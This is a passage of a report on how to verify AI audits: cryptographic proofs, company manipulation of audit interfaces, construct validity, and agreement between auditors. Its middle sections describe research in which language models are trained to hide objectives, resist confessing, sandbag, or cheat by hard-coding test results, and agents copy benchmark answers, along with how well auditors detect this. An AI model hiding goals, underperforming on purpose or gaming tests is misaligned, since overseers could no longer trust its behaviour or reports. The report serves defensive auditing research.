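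The two sources need not match perfectly. An audit interface might have a field for sex, for example, while the public application form has only a name. The auditor can guess sex from first names, and in the paper's dataset of French names a simple rule was right 94.2 per cent of the time. If the auditor cross-checks 127 cases, wrong guesses should produce about seven mismatches even when the company is honest. The auditor reports manipulation only if there are more mismatches than wrong guesses can plausibly explain.

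In the experiment, a model that predicted incomes strongly favoured men, and the simulated company changed 32 per cent of the women's negative results to make the model look fair. Cross-checking 127 cases, out of a budget of 750 queries, gave a 70 per cent chance of detecting the manipulation.

The auditor must estimate the matching method's error rate independently. If the company supplies the figure, it can exaggerate the expected number of innocent mismatches until the evidence of manipulation disappears. The second source must also be genuine, which it won't be if the company recognises auditors on its public site and treats them differently.

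Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's questions as well. The company first commits to answers for a large set of cases. The auditor then looks up some of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which entries someone reads. A few of the cases are "canaries", for which the auditor already knows the model's real answer. On data about criminal defendants, with 50 canaries, the estimated chance of catching a company that hid racial disparities rose from 68 to 90 per cent.

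Most of this gain depends on the company being cautious. The calculation assumes that the company, unable to tell which cases count, removes the whole disparity to be safe, although removing half would have satisfied the auditor. A company content with roughly an even chance of passing could alter about the same share of answers as before. The method also helped little when the groups were very unequal in size. On a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group made up 8 per cent of the cases, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

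### Proofs about a secret model

Cryptography can also remove the need to trust the company's answers about its model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that doesn't reveal the model but prevents the company from later claiming that it committed to a different one. The company then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement about the committed model is true, such as that it meets the four-fifths rule on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else about the model. If the statement is false, the company has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes the verifier's check.

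The main obstacle has been computing time. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proved individual fairness (similar treatment for similar people) for small neural networks. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reached much larger models by not running them on a dataset. Instead, it calculates an upper bound on unfairness from the model's weights and summary statistics about the population, such as the difference between men's and women's averages on each feature. The bound holds for any population with those statistics, but a fair model could fail if the bound is far above its actual unfairness. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) checks real decisions, and *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) covers the training data as well as the model.

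| Work | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues, *FairProof* | 130 parameters | About four minutes per decision |
| Zhang and colleagues, *FairZK* | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds for one proof of fairness |
| Franzese and colleagues, *OATH* | 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds per decision for the customer, plus 9.7 seconds per decision on average in the later audit |
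| *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* | An image classifier | $2,417 |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the proofs establish different things. OATH's averages also add up to a large total. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OATH would take 343,000 seconds, or about four days, to prove the fairness of a network with only 62,000 parameters. Proofs about large language models are harder still. They cite a system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model produced one particular output. At 15 minutes each, 400 outputs would take 100 hours.

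Methods less demanding than full zero-knowledge proofs may be good enough for some audits. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which nobody wants to rely on trusted hardware and others may need to recheck the evidence. For a constant stream of decisions it recommends verifying a sample, and secure processors can be enough where everyone trusts the hardware. Proofs about how a company trained its model are less developed, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes researchers as beginning to formalise and prototype them.

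### From the committed model to the model in use

A valid proof covers only the model the company committed to. The company could prove that one hiring model is fair and use another to reject applicants. It could also choose an unusually easy dataset for the proof. Zhang and colleagues leave it to a later step for each customer to verify that a decision came from the committed model. Proving this for every decision can be very slow.

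Franzese and colleagues instead use receipts, which are signed records of the question and answer that the customer and the company exchange when the customer submits a case. The customer also sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which reveals nothing about its contents. During the audit, the company must prove in zero knowledge that its records match the fingerprints, that the model it committed to produced the answers, and that the answers meet the fairness criterion. The auditor checks the first two claims on a random sample, so the guarantee covers the vast majority of decisions, but a few substitutions could go undetected.

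The system assumes that customers do not collude with the company, that the company cannot invent customers, and that customers submit truthful data. The first assumption is questionable for hiring software, because the customer is an employer who may also face legal trouble if the model discriminates. Rejected applicants have the strongest reason to keep a receipt, but they never deal with the software company. A version for hiring would probably have to give applicants receipts too.

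Proofs also depend on their input data, and a proof about a model cannot show that this data, such as an applicant's record, is true. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* discusses an audit of Twitter in which the auditor would need separate evidence that the input data was valid and that the company had prepared it correctly for the model.

### What the law would need to require

An audit that relies solely on the company's own interface establishes only how that interface responded to the auditor's queries. To establish more, the auditor needs powers that the company cannot grant or withdraw as it likes.

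The auditing game assumes that a company must stand by its earlier answers. In practice, this constrains the company only if the auditor may repeat the questions months later and the company faces a penalty for unexplained changes. Since companies also update models for good reasons, the law would have to make them keep old versions and report replacements. Otherwise the auditor couldn't tell an honest update from a deliberate switch.

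Auditors also need access to the product the public uses. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue in their two-source paper that the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act focus on dedicated audit interfaces and don't address public ones. They add that the company should not influence the data auditors use to calibrate the comparison. In their 2025 paper, they note that regulatory practice requires auditors to give companies advance notice, which makes it easier for them to prepare special answers. The criterion should be public so that companies know what to comply with, but the test cases and reference data should stay secret until the audit is over.

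Godinot and colleagues conclude from the capacity result that regulators should have more than black-box access, or explore certificates based on cryptographic proofs. An auditor who inspects a model's weights, like one who relies on a proof about a committed model, still has to confirm that the model produces the decisions people receive, by checking deployment records or comparing real outputs. This sort of confidence belongs to the highest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, which is not yet feasible.

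The law should also treat unfairness and manipulation as separate findings, as the two-source method does. A company might give auditors false answers about a fair model or honest answers about an unfair one, and the appropriate penalties differ. For the hiring model, the report would give the ratio, the version tested and the interface the auditor used, and state whether anyone had checked that the same version was rejecting real applicants.

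## How can one tell whether an audit's finding is right?

An auditor can get genuine answers from the right model, calculate correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. The test may measure something other than what the criterion is about, or the auditor may overlook a fault. These problems are separate from sampling error and cheating by the auditee. To find out how often audits are wrong, researchers need to compare their findings with those from another measure or another auditor, or with a system's known faults.

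### When the measure is the problem

ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS reached opposite verdicts on the same data because ProPublica compared false positive rates and the developer compared the reliability of the risk scores. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that analyses can conflict in this way whenever nobody has specified which kind of fairness the system has to satisfy.

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, R the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right, and C the share of reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk. Then

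false positive rate = C × p / (1 − p) × (1 − R) / R.

In the earlier invented example, R and C were both 80 per cent in each group. The formula gives a false positive rate of 20 per cent for a group in which half the people reoffend, and 5 per cent for one in which a fifth do. So if two groups reoffend at different rates, a program with the same R and C for both must have different false positive rates, unless its high-risk labels are never wrong. The two sides could therefore reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

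Both sides' measures also rely on records of new arrests or charges, because nobody observes reoffending directly. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate that group's reoffending, and the error affects both measures.

This is a problem of construct validity, which psychologists first studied because they wanted to test for things nobody can observe, like personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies psychologists' methods to benchmarks, the standard tests of language models. A valid test should cover all the important parts of what it claims to measure, and its scores should predict behaviour in real settings. Its scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of different things (discriminant validity). For example,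 *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree.

People might call both the ratio of selection rates and the paired applications in the hiring example "bias tests", but they measure different things, so a model can fail one and pass the other. A report that calls either result "bias" without naming the test will mislead some readers.

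Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) examines ten influential benchmarks for aspects of real use that they leave out, and argues for the claim in its title.

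An AI agent can also get a good score by finding the answer to a question online and copying it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) uses an automatic detector to look for this behaviour in 2,385 recorded attempts at tasks from 15 benchmarks. The researchers compared the detector's verdicts with their own labels on a small sample of science questions. Excluding three out-of-scope cases, the detector caught 29 of 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones, so it reported 31 copied answers instead of 38. Readers can use these error rates, which most audits don't report, to correct the detector's counts on similar questions, although the sample is small and the human labels may contain mistakes too.

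### Would a second auditor agree?

Researchers know very little about whether two independent teams would reach the same conclusion about one deployed system. One could test this by giving two firms the same hiring model, records and criterion, and comparing their reports. But often there is no completed audit to compare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI systems as integrated wholes, finds that over 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor would be.

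Some evidence of how well experts agree comes from coding published papers, which is probably easier than auditing a company. In Bean and colleagues' review, two experts separately answered 30 fixed questions about a random 46 of the papers. Their average agreement was 0.52 on a version of kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

AI auditors disagree as well. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each audited the same 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts. The Google and Anthropic models flagged about 26 per cent of the solutions, and the OpenAI model flagged 46 per cent. All three flagged the same 22 per cent, and a majority flagged 29.5 per cent. These figures imply that the three gave the same verdict on about three-quarters of the solutions, with a kappa of roughly 0.6.

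Much of this disagreement is about strictness. A comparison of two systems by the same strict auditor may still be sound, but when an auditor checks one system against a fixed limit, its strictness can decide whether the system passes. *CUAAudit* (2026), which measures agreement between AI auditors of agents that operate computers, suggests that agreement can also be low because the final screen doesn't make clear whether the agent completed its task.

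High agreement can be misleading too, because auditors may share blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a model of correlated failures from reliability engineering. Suppose two auditors each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ. Then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each misses 20 per cent of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, both will miss 4 per cent. If ρ is 0.5, both will miss 12 per cent. A panel of n such auditors is worth only

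n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, even a thousand auditors are worth no more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to roughly two independent votes. So if several AI auditors clear the hiring model, a reader should ask how different they are before taking much comfort from it.

### Experiments with planted faults

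Researchers can test auditors more directly by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. They call such models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals. In 2025 Samuel Marks of the AI company Anthropic and colleagues described an influential experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue the objective of pleasing reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

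*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded. Those three could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. This suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team worked under the restriction. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the restricted team.

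The experiment also had no sound models, so it could not measure how often auditors report a fault that isn't there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models in a blind test for models that underperform on purpose. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, then two of five with additional methods. Their mistakes included false alarms.

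Sheshadri and colleagues wanted an experiment they could repeat many times, so they replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of a language model, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The four versions differ in whether the model learned the behaviour from example conversations or from documents describing it, and in how it was trained not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

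With only a chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Tools that gave access to internals did worse than the best black-box tools, and one that steered the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The type of target mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

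These rates are generous because each model had only one planted behaviour, so an agent could succeed with nine of its ten guesses wrong. A company would have trouble acting on an audit like that. Every target also had a planted fault, so the rates do not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. However, the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

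Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. A white-box tool identified internal features related to the input and output of these problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Testing the tool alone would not have revealed this weakness.

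### How much access, data and computing power?

Arguments about auditors' access often assume that more is better. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying access, the number of queries and computing power together. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose what the auditor has to find out, such as the gap between two groups' average predictions.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as the average error of the estimate.
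3. Design a "probe", a small neural network that turns the auditor's evidence into an answer.
4. List the resources and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of resources.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw curves through the combinations with equal scores.

If a single curve runs from high access with few queries to low access with many queries, an auditor can trade access for data. The procedure requires full access and known answers, so it is meant for laboratory researchers, and its results can inform what real auditors receive. Each score is a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve with those resources, because a better probe might always exist.

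Goyal and colleagues applied the procedure to three tasks. They measured computing power by the number of parameters in the probe.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's task | Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | Detect when the developer returns the model's response to a different input | Decide whether a reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
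| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 to each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts from each model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Most useful resource | Data and computing power | Access | Access, mainly to one hidden layer |

For fairness, larger probes reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees the outputs already has the relevant information. Some of the benefit of larger probes probably comes from the experiment's design, since the probe has to learn how to estimate a difference between averages, which a human auditor already knows how to do.

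For manipulation and lies, the measure of success was AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes with access only to the classifier's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.50 on the manipulation task, however many queries they had. Access to the numerical score behind each prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the hidden layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains traces of the input the model really processed. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

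Access to one hidden layer improved the lie detectors by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, they averaged 0.92, compared with 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98.

These detectors were trained on one kind of lie, in which the model's instructions told it to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. With full access and maximum data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, where a model under pressure gives a different answer than it gives in neutral conditions, detectors for two of the language models scored 0.49 and 0.47. An auditor who had tested the detectors only on the familiar kind would have badly overestimated them. More data often made the detectors slightly worse on new kinds, probably because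 they became too specialised.

The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the lies come from a benchmark. The curves also plot the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would in a typical run. The broad pattern is plausible, but the exact trade-off between access and data may not hold for other systems.

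Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, partly because a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but can't, without further assumptions, guarantee that none exists. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor could ask many questions while posing as a conservative or a liberal and find no difference in the answers. It would be stronger evidence against sycophancy if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user it was talking to. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to be able to fine-tune a model, because further training can bring back harmful abilities that the developer's safety training had only suppressed.

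The fairness result doesn't refute this argument, which is mainly about rare failures and hidden properties, because a fairness gap is an average over ordinary outputs, where queries should work best. The result also fits the position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which Sarah Cen also co-wrote, that black-box access is the minimum and some questions may require other evidence. The manipulation result supports Casper and colleagues, because probes given only the predictions could do no better than guessing.

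In these experiments, more access did not always help. Goyal and colleagues' detectors sometimes did worse on new kinds of lies when they had access to more of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent wasted time on false leads after a white-box tool led models to admit to misconduct they had not committed. By Blackwell's theorem, extra information can't hurt an auditor who makes perfect use of it, so these failures are weaknesses in current methods, and better methods might reverse the result.

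"Black-box" access can also mean different things. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tools observe only the target's outputs, but they make it continue raw text, write the user's next message or begin its reply with words the auditor chose. An ordinary chat window allows none of this, so a company could grant black-box access and still withhold the most effective black-box methods.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. For the hiring model, a regulator interested in selection rates should probably insist on plenty of applicant records before pressing for access to the weights. If it suspects that the company is returning false answers, access to the model's internals matters much more.

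### From planted faults to natural ones

Auditors may find natural faults less often than planted ones, which would make success rates on planted faults less useful. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations. A fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven methods to train 61 small language models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then trained 96 more models, most of them on the outputs of the first 61.

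They tested a white-box tool called an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity. With this tool, an AI investigator identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the original models, but only 16.3 per cent of the time in models that had learned from them. When the researchers blended the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, the rate was 10.8 per cent, and 4.8 per cent in models that had learned from those versions. Even when models show a quirk about equally often, it can therefore be several times harder to find in some than in others, depending on how they acquired it. No planting method consistently made quirks the easiest or hardest to find across all quirks and tools, so a single correction factor would not work.

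However, greater realism doesn't always make a fault harder to find, because careless planting can damage a model's other abilities and destroy evidence. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives the example of models trained to make a car-buying decision with a single "yes" or "no". When asked to explain the decision, the damaged version gave no reasons, which left an auditor with less evidence.

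Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined the 163 versions that showed their bias reliably, and the researchers checked how closely each still resembled the original model. For the racial bias, a white-box tool revealed more of the bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For a gender bias, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). Wang and colleagues do not claim that realism caused these differences. Still, an auditor can't assume that success rates on planted faults are consistently too high or consistently too low as estimates of success on real ones.

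The test scenario needs to be realistic too. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that invented scenarios can be contrived and can reveal that the model is being tested. Its method starts with a record of a real coding session, which an AI auditor continues for several turns. This makes the setting more natural, but nobody knows in advance which faults the auditor should find.

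Two auditors' lists could still give a rough idea of how many natural faults remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one auditor finds 12 faults in a system, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, so the 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together they found 16 different faults, so about four remain undiscovered. This assumes that the auditors worked independently and that all faults were equally easy to find. If the auditors tend to miss the same faults, their lists will overlap more and the estimate of undiscovered faults will be too low.

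## What can AI auditing take from financial auditing?

Financial auditors can't count the errors they miss either. They manage this with rules about who does what, which benchmarks an auditor may use and how much risk an opinion may carry. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes many of these rules, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) extends them to subjects such as sustainability reports or compliance with a law. An auditor could also apply it to the hiring model.

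### Roles and criteria

ISAE 3000 distinguishes five roles:

| Role | Task | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The software company |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria to it | The company's data team, which calculates the ratio of 0.70 |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms with the auditor | The software company, a regulator or an employer |
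| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and gives a conclusion | The auditor |
| Intended users | Make decisions based on the report | Employers and regulators |

Under ISAE 3000, the auditor can't be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. But the software company can fill the first three roles in the table at once, so the standard allows a company to hire its own auditor. When a report could have many readers, the auditor may limit the intended users to "major stakeholders with significant and common interests", which could easily mean employers and regulators but not rejected applicants.

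Before accepting the work, the auditor has to decide whether the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria have five characteristics, and the four-fifths rule does reasonably well on some of them:

| Characteristic | Meaning | The four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Helps the intended users decide | Useful to an employer worried about legal exposure |
| Completeness | Omits nothing likely to affect their decisions | Doubtful on its own, since it ignores accuracy |
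| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results | Only if they use the same cut-off, period and applicants |
| Neutrality | Produces information free from bias | At risk if the company picks a flattering period |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the result | Simple, though easy to mistake for a legal verdict |

The intended users must also be able to see the criteria. Vague expectations are not suitable criteria, so an auditor could not accept "the model is fair". If suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject, such as selection rates, the auditor can examine that part but may have to make clear that the report covers only that part.

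Unless something suggests otherwise, auditors can presume criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them or a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent process. If a company writes its own limit for an acceptable ratio, the auditor can't presume the limit is suitable and has to do more work to establish that it isn't misleading.

### What a clean opinion covers

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor does the measuring and the auditor gives an opinion on the result, as when the software company calculates the 0.70 ratio and the auditor checks it. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring, in this case by collecting the applicants' records and calculating the ratio. The IAASB wrote the detailed requirements of ISAE 3000 for attestation, so auditors have to adapt them for direct work.

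An attestation opinion is about the company's statement, so it depends on how that statement is worded. If the company correctly states that the ratio is 0.70, it can get a clean opinion, but if it states that the model meets the four-fifths rule, the same evidence should lead to an adverse opinion. A company that openly reports breaking a rule can still get a clean opinion on its report, though the auditor must draw readers' attention to the breach. An employer who reads only the word "assured" on the software company's website wouldn't know which statement the opinion covered or whether the auditor had pointed out a breach.

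Either kind of engagement can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the company has stated the ratio correctly in all material respects. The auditor might trace a sample of applicants back to the original records, rerun the model, and test whether the company's logging system works. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts more risk. The auditor might interview the data team and recalculate the ratio from the company's spreadsheet, then report that nothing has come to light to suggest a material error.

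Limited assurance can range from just above trivial to just below reasonable assurance, so the report has to summarise what the auditor did. ISAE 3000 also does not let an auditor switch to limited assurance just because they can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance. If the software company refused to hand over its old model versions, it could not get a clean limited assurance report instead.

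### The audit risk model

Financial auditors often divide the risk of wrongly giving a clean opinion into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Suppose the software company states that its model meets the four-fifths rule. Inherent risk is the chance that this statement would be materially wrong if nobody at the company checked it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks would fail to catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would also miss it. The auditor can directly influence only detection risk.

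If the target for audit risk is 5 per cent, and the auditor puts inherent risk at 80 per cent and control risk at 50 per cent, then

detection risk = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent.

The statement has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong before the audit, so the auditor has to catch seven out of eight such errors. If better checks at the company reduced control risk to 10 per cent, the auditor could miss five out of eight and still meet the target.

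The chance that a clean report is wrong is higher than 5 per cent, because the 5 per cent is a share of all engagements, not only those that end in a clean report. In 100 engagements like this one, 40 statements would be wrong and the auditor would clear 5 of them. If the auditor also cleared all 60 correct statements, 5 of the 65 clean reports would be wrong, or about 8 per cent.

The formula can also mislead an auditor who uses the same kind of test as the company. Detection risk has to refer to errors that the company's checks missed, which may be unusually hard to find. Suppose the auditor's test catches seven out of eight errors in general, but only half of those that the company's similar test missed. Audit risk is then 0.40 × 0.50 = 20 per cent, four times the target. Deliberate deception raises the risk further, because the company's controls then offer no protection. ISAE 3000 requires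 scepticism but usually lets auditors accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, which would be dangerous in an audit where the company can quietly substitute another model.

AI auditors have few good figures to put into the formula. The AI agent that searched language models for planted behaviours succeeded in 58 per cent of runs with its best tool, which implies a detection risk of 42 per cent. At that level, an auditor could meet the 5 per cent target only if the chance of a fault surviving the company's own checks was below about 12 per cent. This is only an illustration, because a planted behaviour is very different from an error in a selection ratio, but it suggests that such an audit could not make up for weak controls.

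The IAASB lists the same three components of risk but regards assessing them as a matter of professional judgement "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". This is sensible for an auditor who has to sign a report by a deadline, but it doesn't help much in working out how often AI audits are wrong.

### Materiality when outputs vary

Under ISAE 3000, an error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of the intended users, alone or together with other errors. Reporting a ratio of 0.79 as 0.80 might change an employer's decision because it turns a fail into a pass, while reporting 0.70 as 0.71 probably would not. Auditors also consider whether an error was deliberate and how many people the subject matter affects. The threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it depends on what users need to know, not on how much checking the auditor does.

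A misstatement is a difference between the reported result and the correct one, which assumes there is one correct result. Suppose the company rebuilds its hiring model on a language model, and the same application can now get different decisions on different runs. Out of 500 men, the new model always selects 150 and selects each of another 100 half of the time. Out of 500 women, it always selects 112 and selects each of another 100 half of the time. On average it selects 200 men and 162 women, a ratio of 0.81. But if these decisions vary independently, the ratio will be below 0.80 in more than a third of runs.

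A company that reports 0.83 from a single run hasn't miscalculated anything. Whether the figure is a misstatement depends on what it is supposed to describe:

- **One particular run.** The figure is correct and inherent risk is low, but the figure is of little use to anyone else.
- **The average over many runs.** The company has overstated it by 0.02. Averaging 25 runs would reduce the typical error from about 0.03 to about 0.006.
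- **How reliably the model meets the rule.** The company should have reported that the model fails in more than a third of runs.

A real applicant normally gets one decision, so an employer with 1,000 applicants sees the results of one run, although a statistician would naturally use the average of many. Rerunning the model also provides no information about other applicants, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 500 people of each sex.

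A second problem, which the ratio doesn't reveal, is that 200 of the 1,000 applicants are getting the equivalent of a coin toss. Those applicants would surely consider this material. Under ISAE 3000, however, the auditor looks at the common needs of the intended users as a group, so the coin tosses might count as material only if employers cared about them too.

### Three gaps in ISAE 3000

Brown wants to build AI assurance on ISAE 3000 but finds that it lacks suitable criteria, guidance for systems with variable outputs, and technically competent auditors.

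Brown regards the lack of criteria as the central problem. Suitable measures of bias depend on the use, the community and the law, and there are no standard safety criteria for generative systems yet. Most AI auditors therefore use criteria developed for a single engagement, as firms auditing under the EU's Digital Services Act had to. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) similarly points out that the parties need to agree on a definition of fairness before an audit starts.

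Brown asks how many outputs make a sufficient sample when outputs vary, and how uncertainty in the results should affect judgements of materiality. Statisticians can answer much of this once somebody has specified the quantity to be estimated and the precision required, as in the example of the 25 runs. Auditors mainly lack an agreed convention, so this may be the easiest of the gaps to close. The IAASB held eight roundtables on AI in the second half of 2025, with over 240 participants, but its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) describes their subject as the use of AI in audit and assurance work, which is separate from guidance on auditing an AI system.

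The competence gap comes partly from training and partly from how the industry is organised. According to Brown, the ability to test AI systems and training in assurance are often found in different firms. ISAE 3000 lets an auditor rely on outside experts, but the auditor keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion and must understand the subject well enough to accept that responsibility. According to RSM's *IAASB issues new amendments on using the work of external experts*, the IAASB has amended the rules on external experts for engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The amendments won't help an accountant who can't judge whether a test of a language model is good.

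Sustainability reporting offers a precedent for filling such gaps. The IAASB approved a separate standard, ISSA 5000, to replace ISAE 3000 for this work, according to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*. It applies to reporting periods from 15 December 2026, according to the magazine's *IAASB withdraws one standard after approval of broader one*. This supports Brown's view that the profession can adapt to new subjects, but it also suggests that a general standard like ISAE 3000 may eventually not be enough. Sustainability auditors also had an advantage because companies were already reporting against widely accepted criteria, whereas an AI version of ISSA 5000 would have far fewer such criteria to refer to.

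### Accounts hold still, AI systems change

A common objection to the comparison is that AI systems are more dynamic and complex than balance sheets. Brown accepts this "as far as it goes" but replies that an audit's logic doesn't depend on its subject. Somebody makes a claim, and an independent professional compares it with evidence under agreed criteria and gives an opinion that others can challenge. Brown also thinks ISAE 3000 suits changing systems better than a fixed certification scheme would, because it is a set of principles rather than a checklist.

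The reply shows that an auditor can form a valid opinion about a changing system, but that opinion may no longer be useful when somebody reads it. An auditor could report that one version of the hiring model had a ratio of 0.70 between January and June, just as a financial auditor reports on last year's accounts, but an employer wants to know how the model will treat applicants next month. Using the audit to predict this relies on Mautz and Sharaf's postulate that what held true in the past will hold in future, which is weakest for systems that companies often update.

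How quickly an audit opinion goes out of date probably depends on its subject. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because new attacks and new versions keep appearing. Assurance about surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, lasts longer, and assurance about governance lasts longest. These judgements are plausible, but they are not measurements. They could also tempt auditors to concentrate on governance because the results stay valid longer, even when the model is the main source of risk.

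Ema and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine AI systems both before launch and in operation, because companies regularly retrain them. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each audit conclusion, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. A material change would automatically downgrade the conclusion until an auditor had reviewed it. For the hiring model, retraining or a new cut-off might trigger a review.

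This requires agreement on which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no such agreement yet. A limit on the share of decisions that change would not work well, because changing the decisions for 20 women was enough to make the original sample meet the four-fifths rule, while changing 200 decisions could leave the ratio unchanged.

### Who pays the auditor

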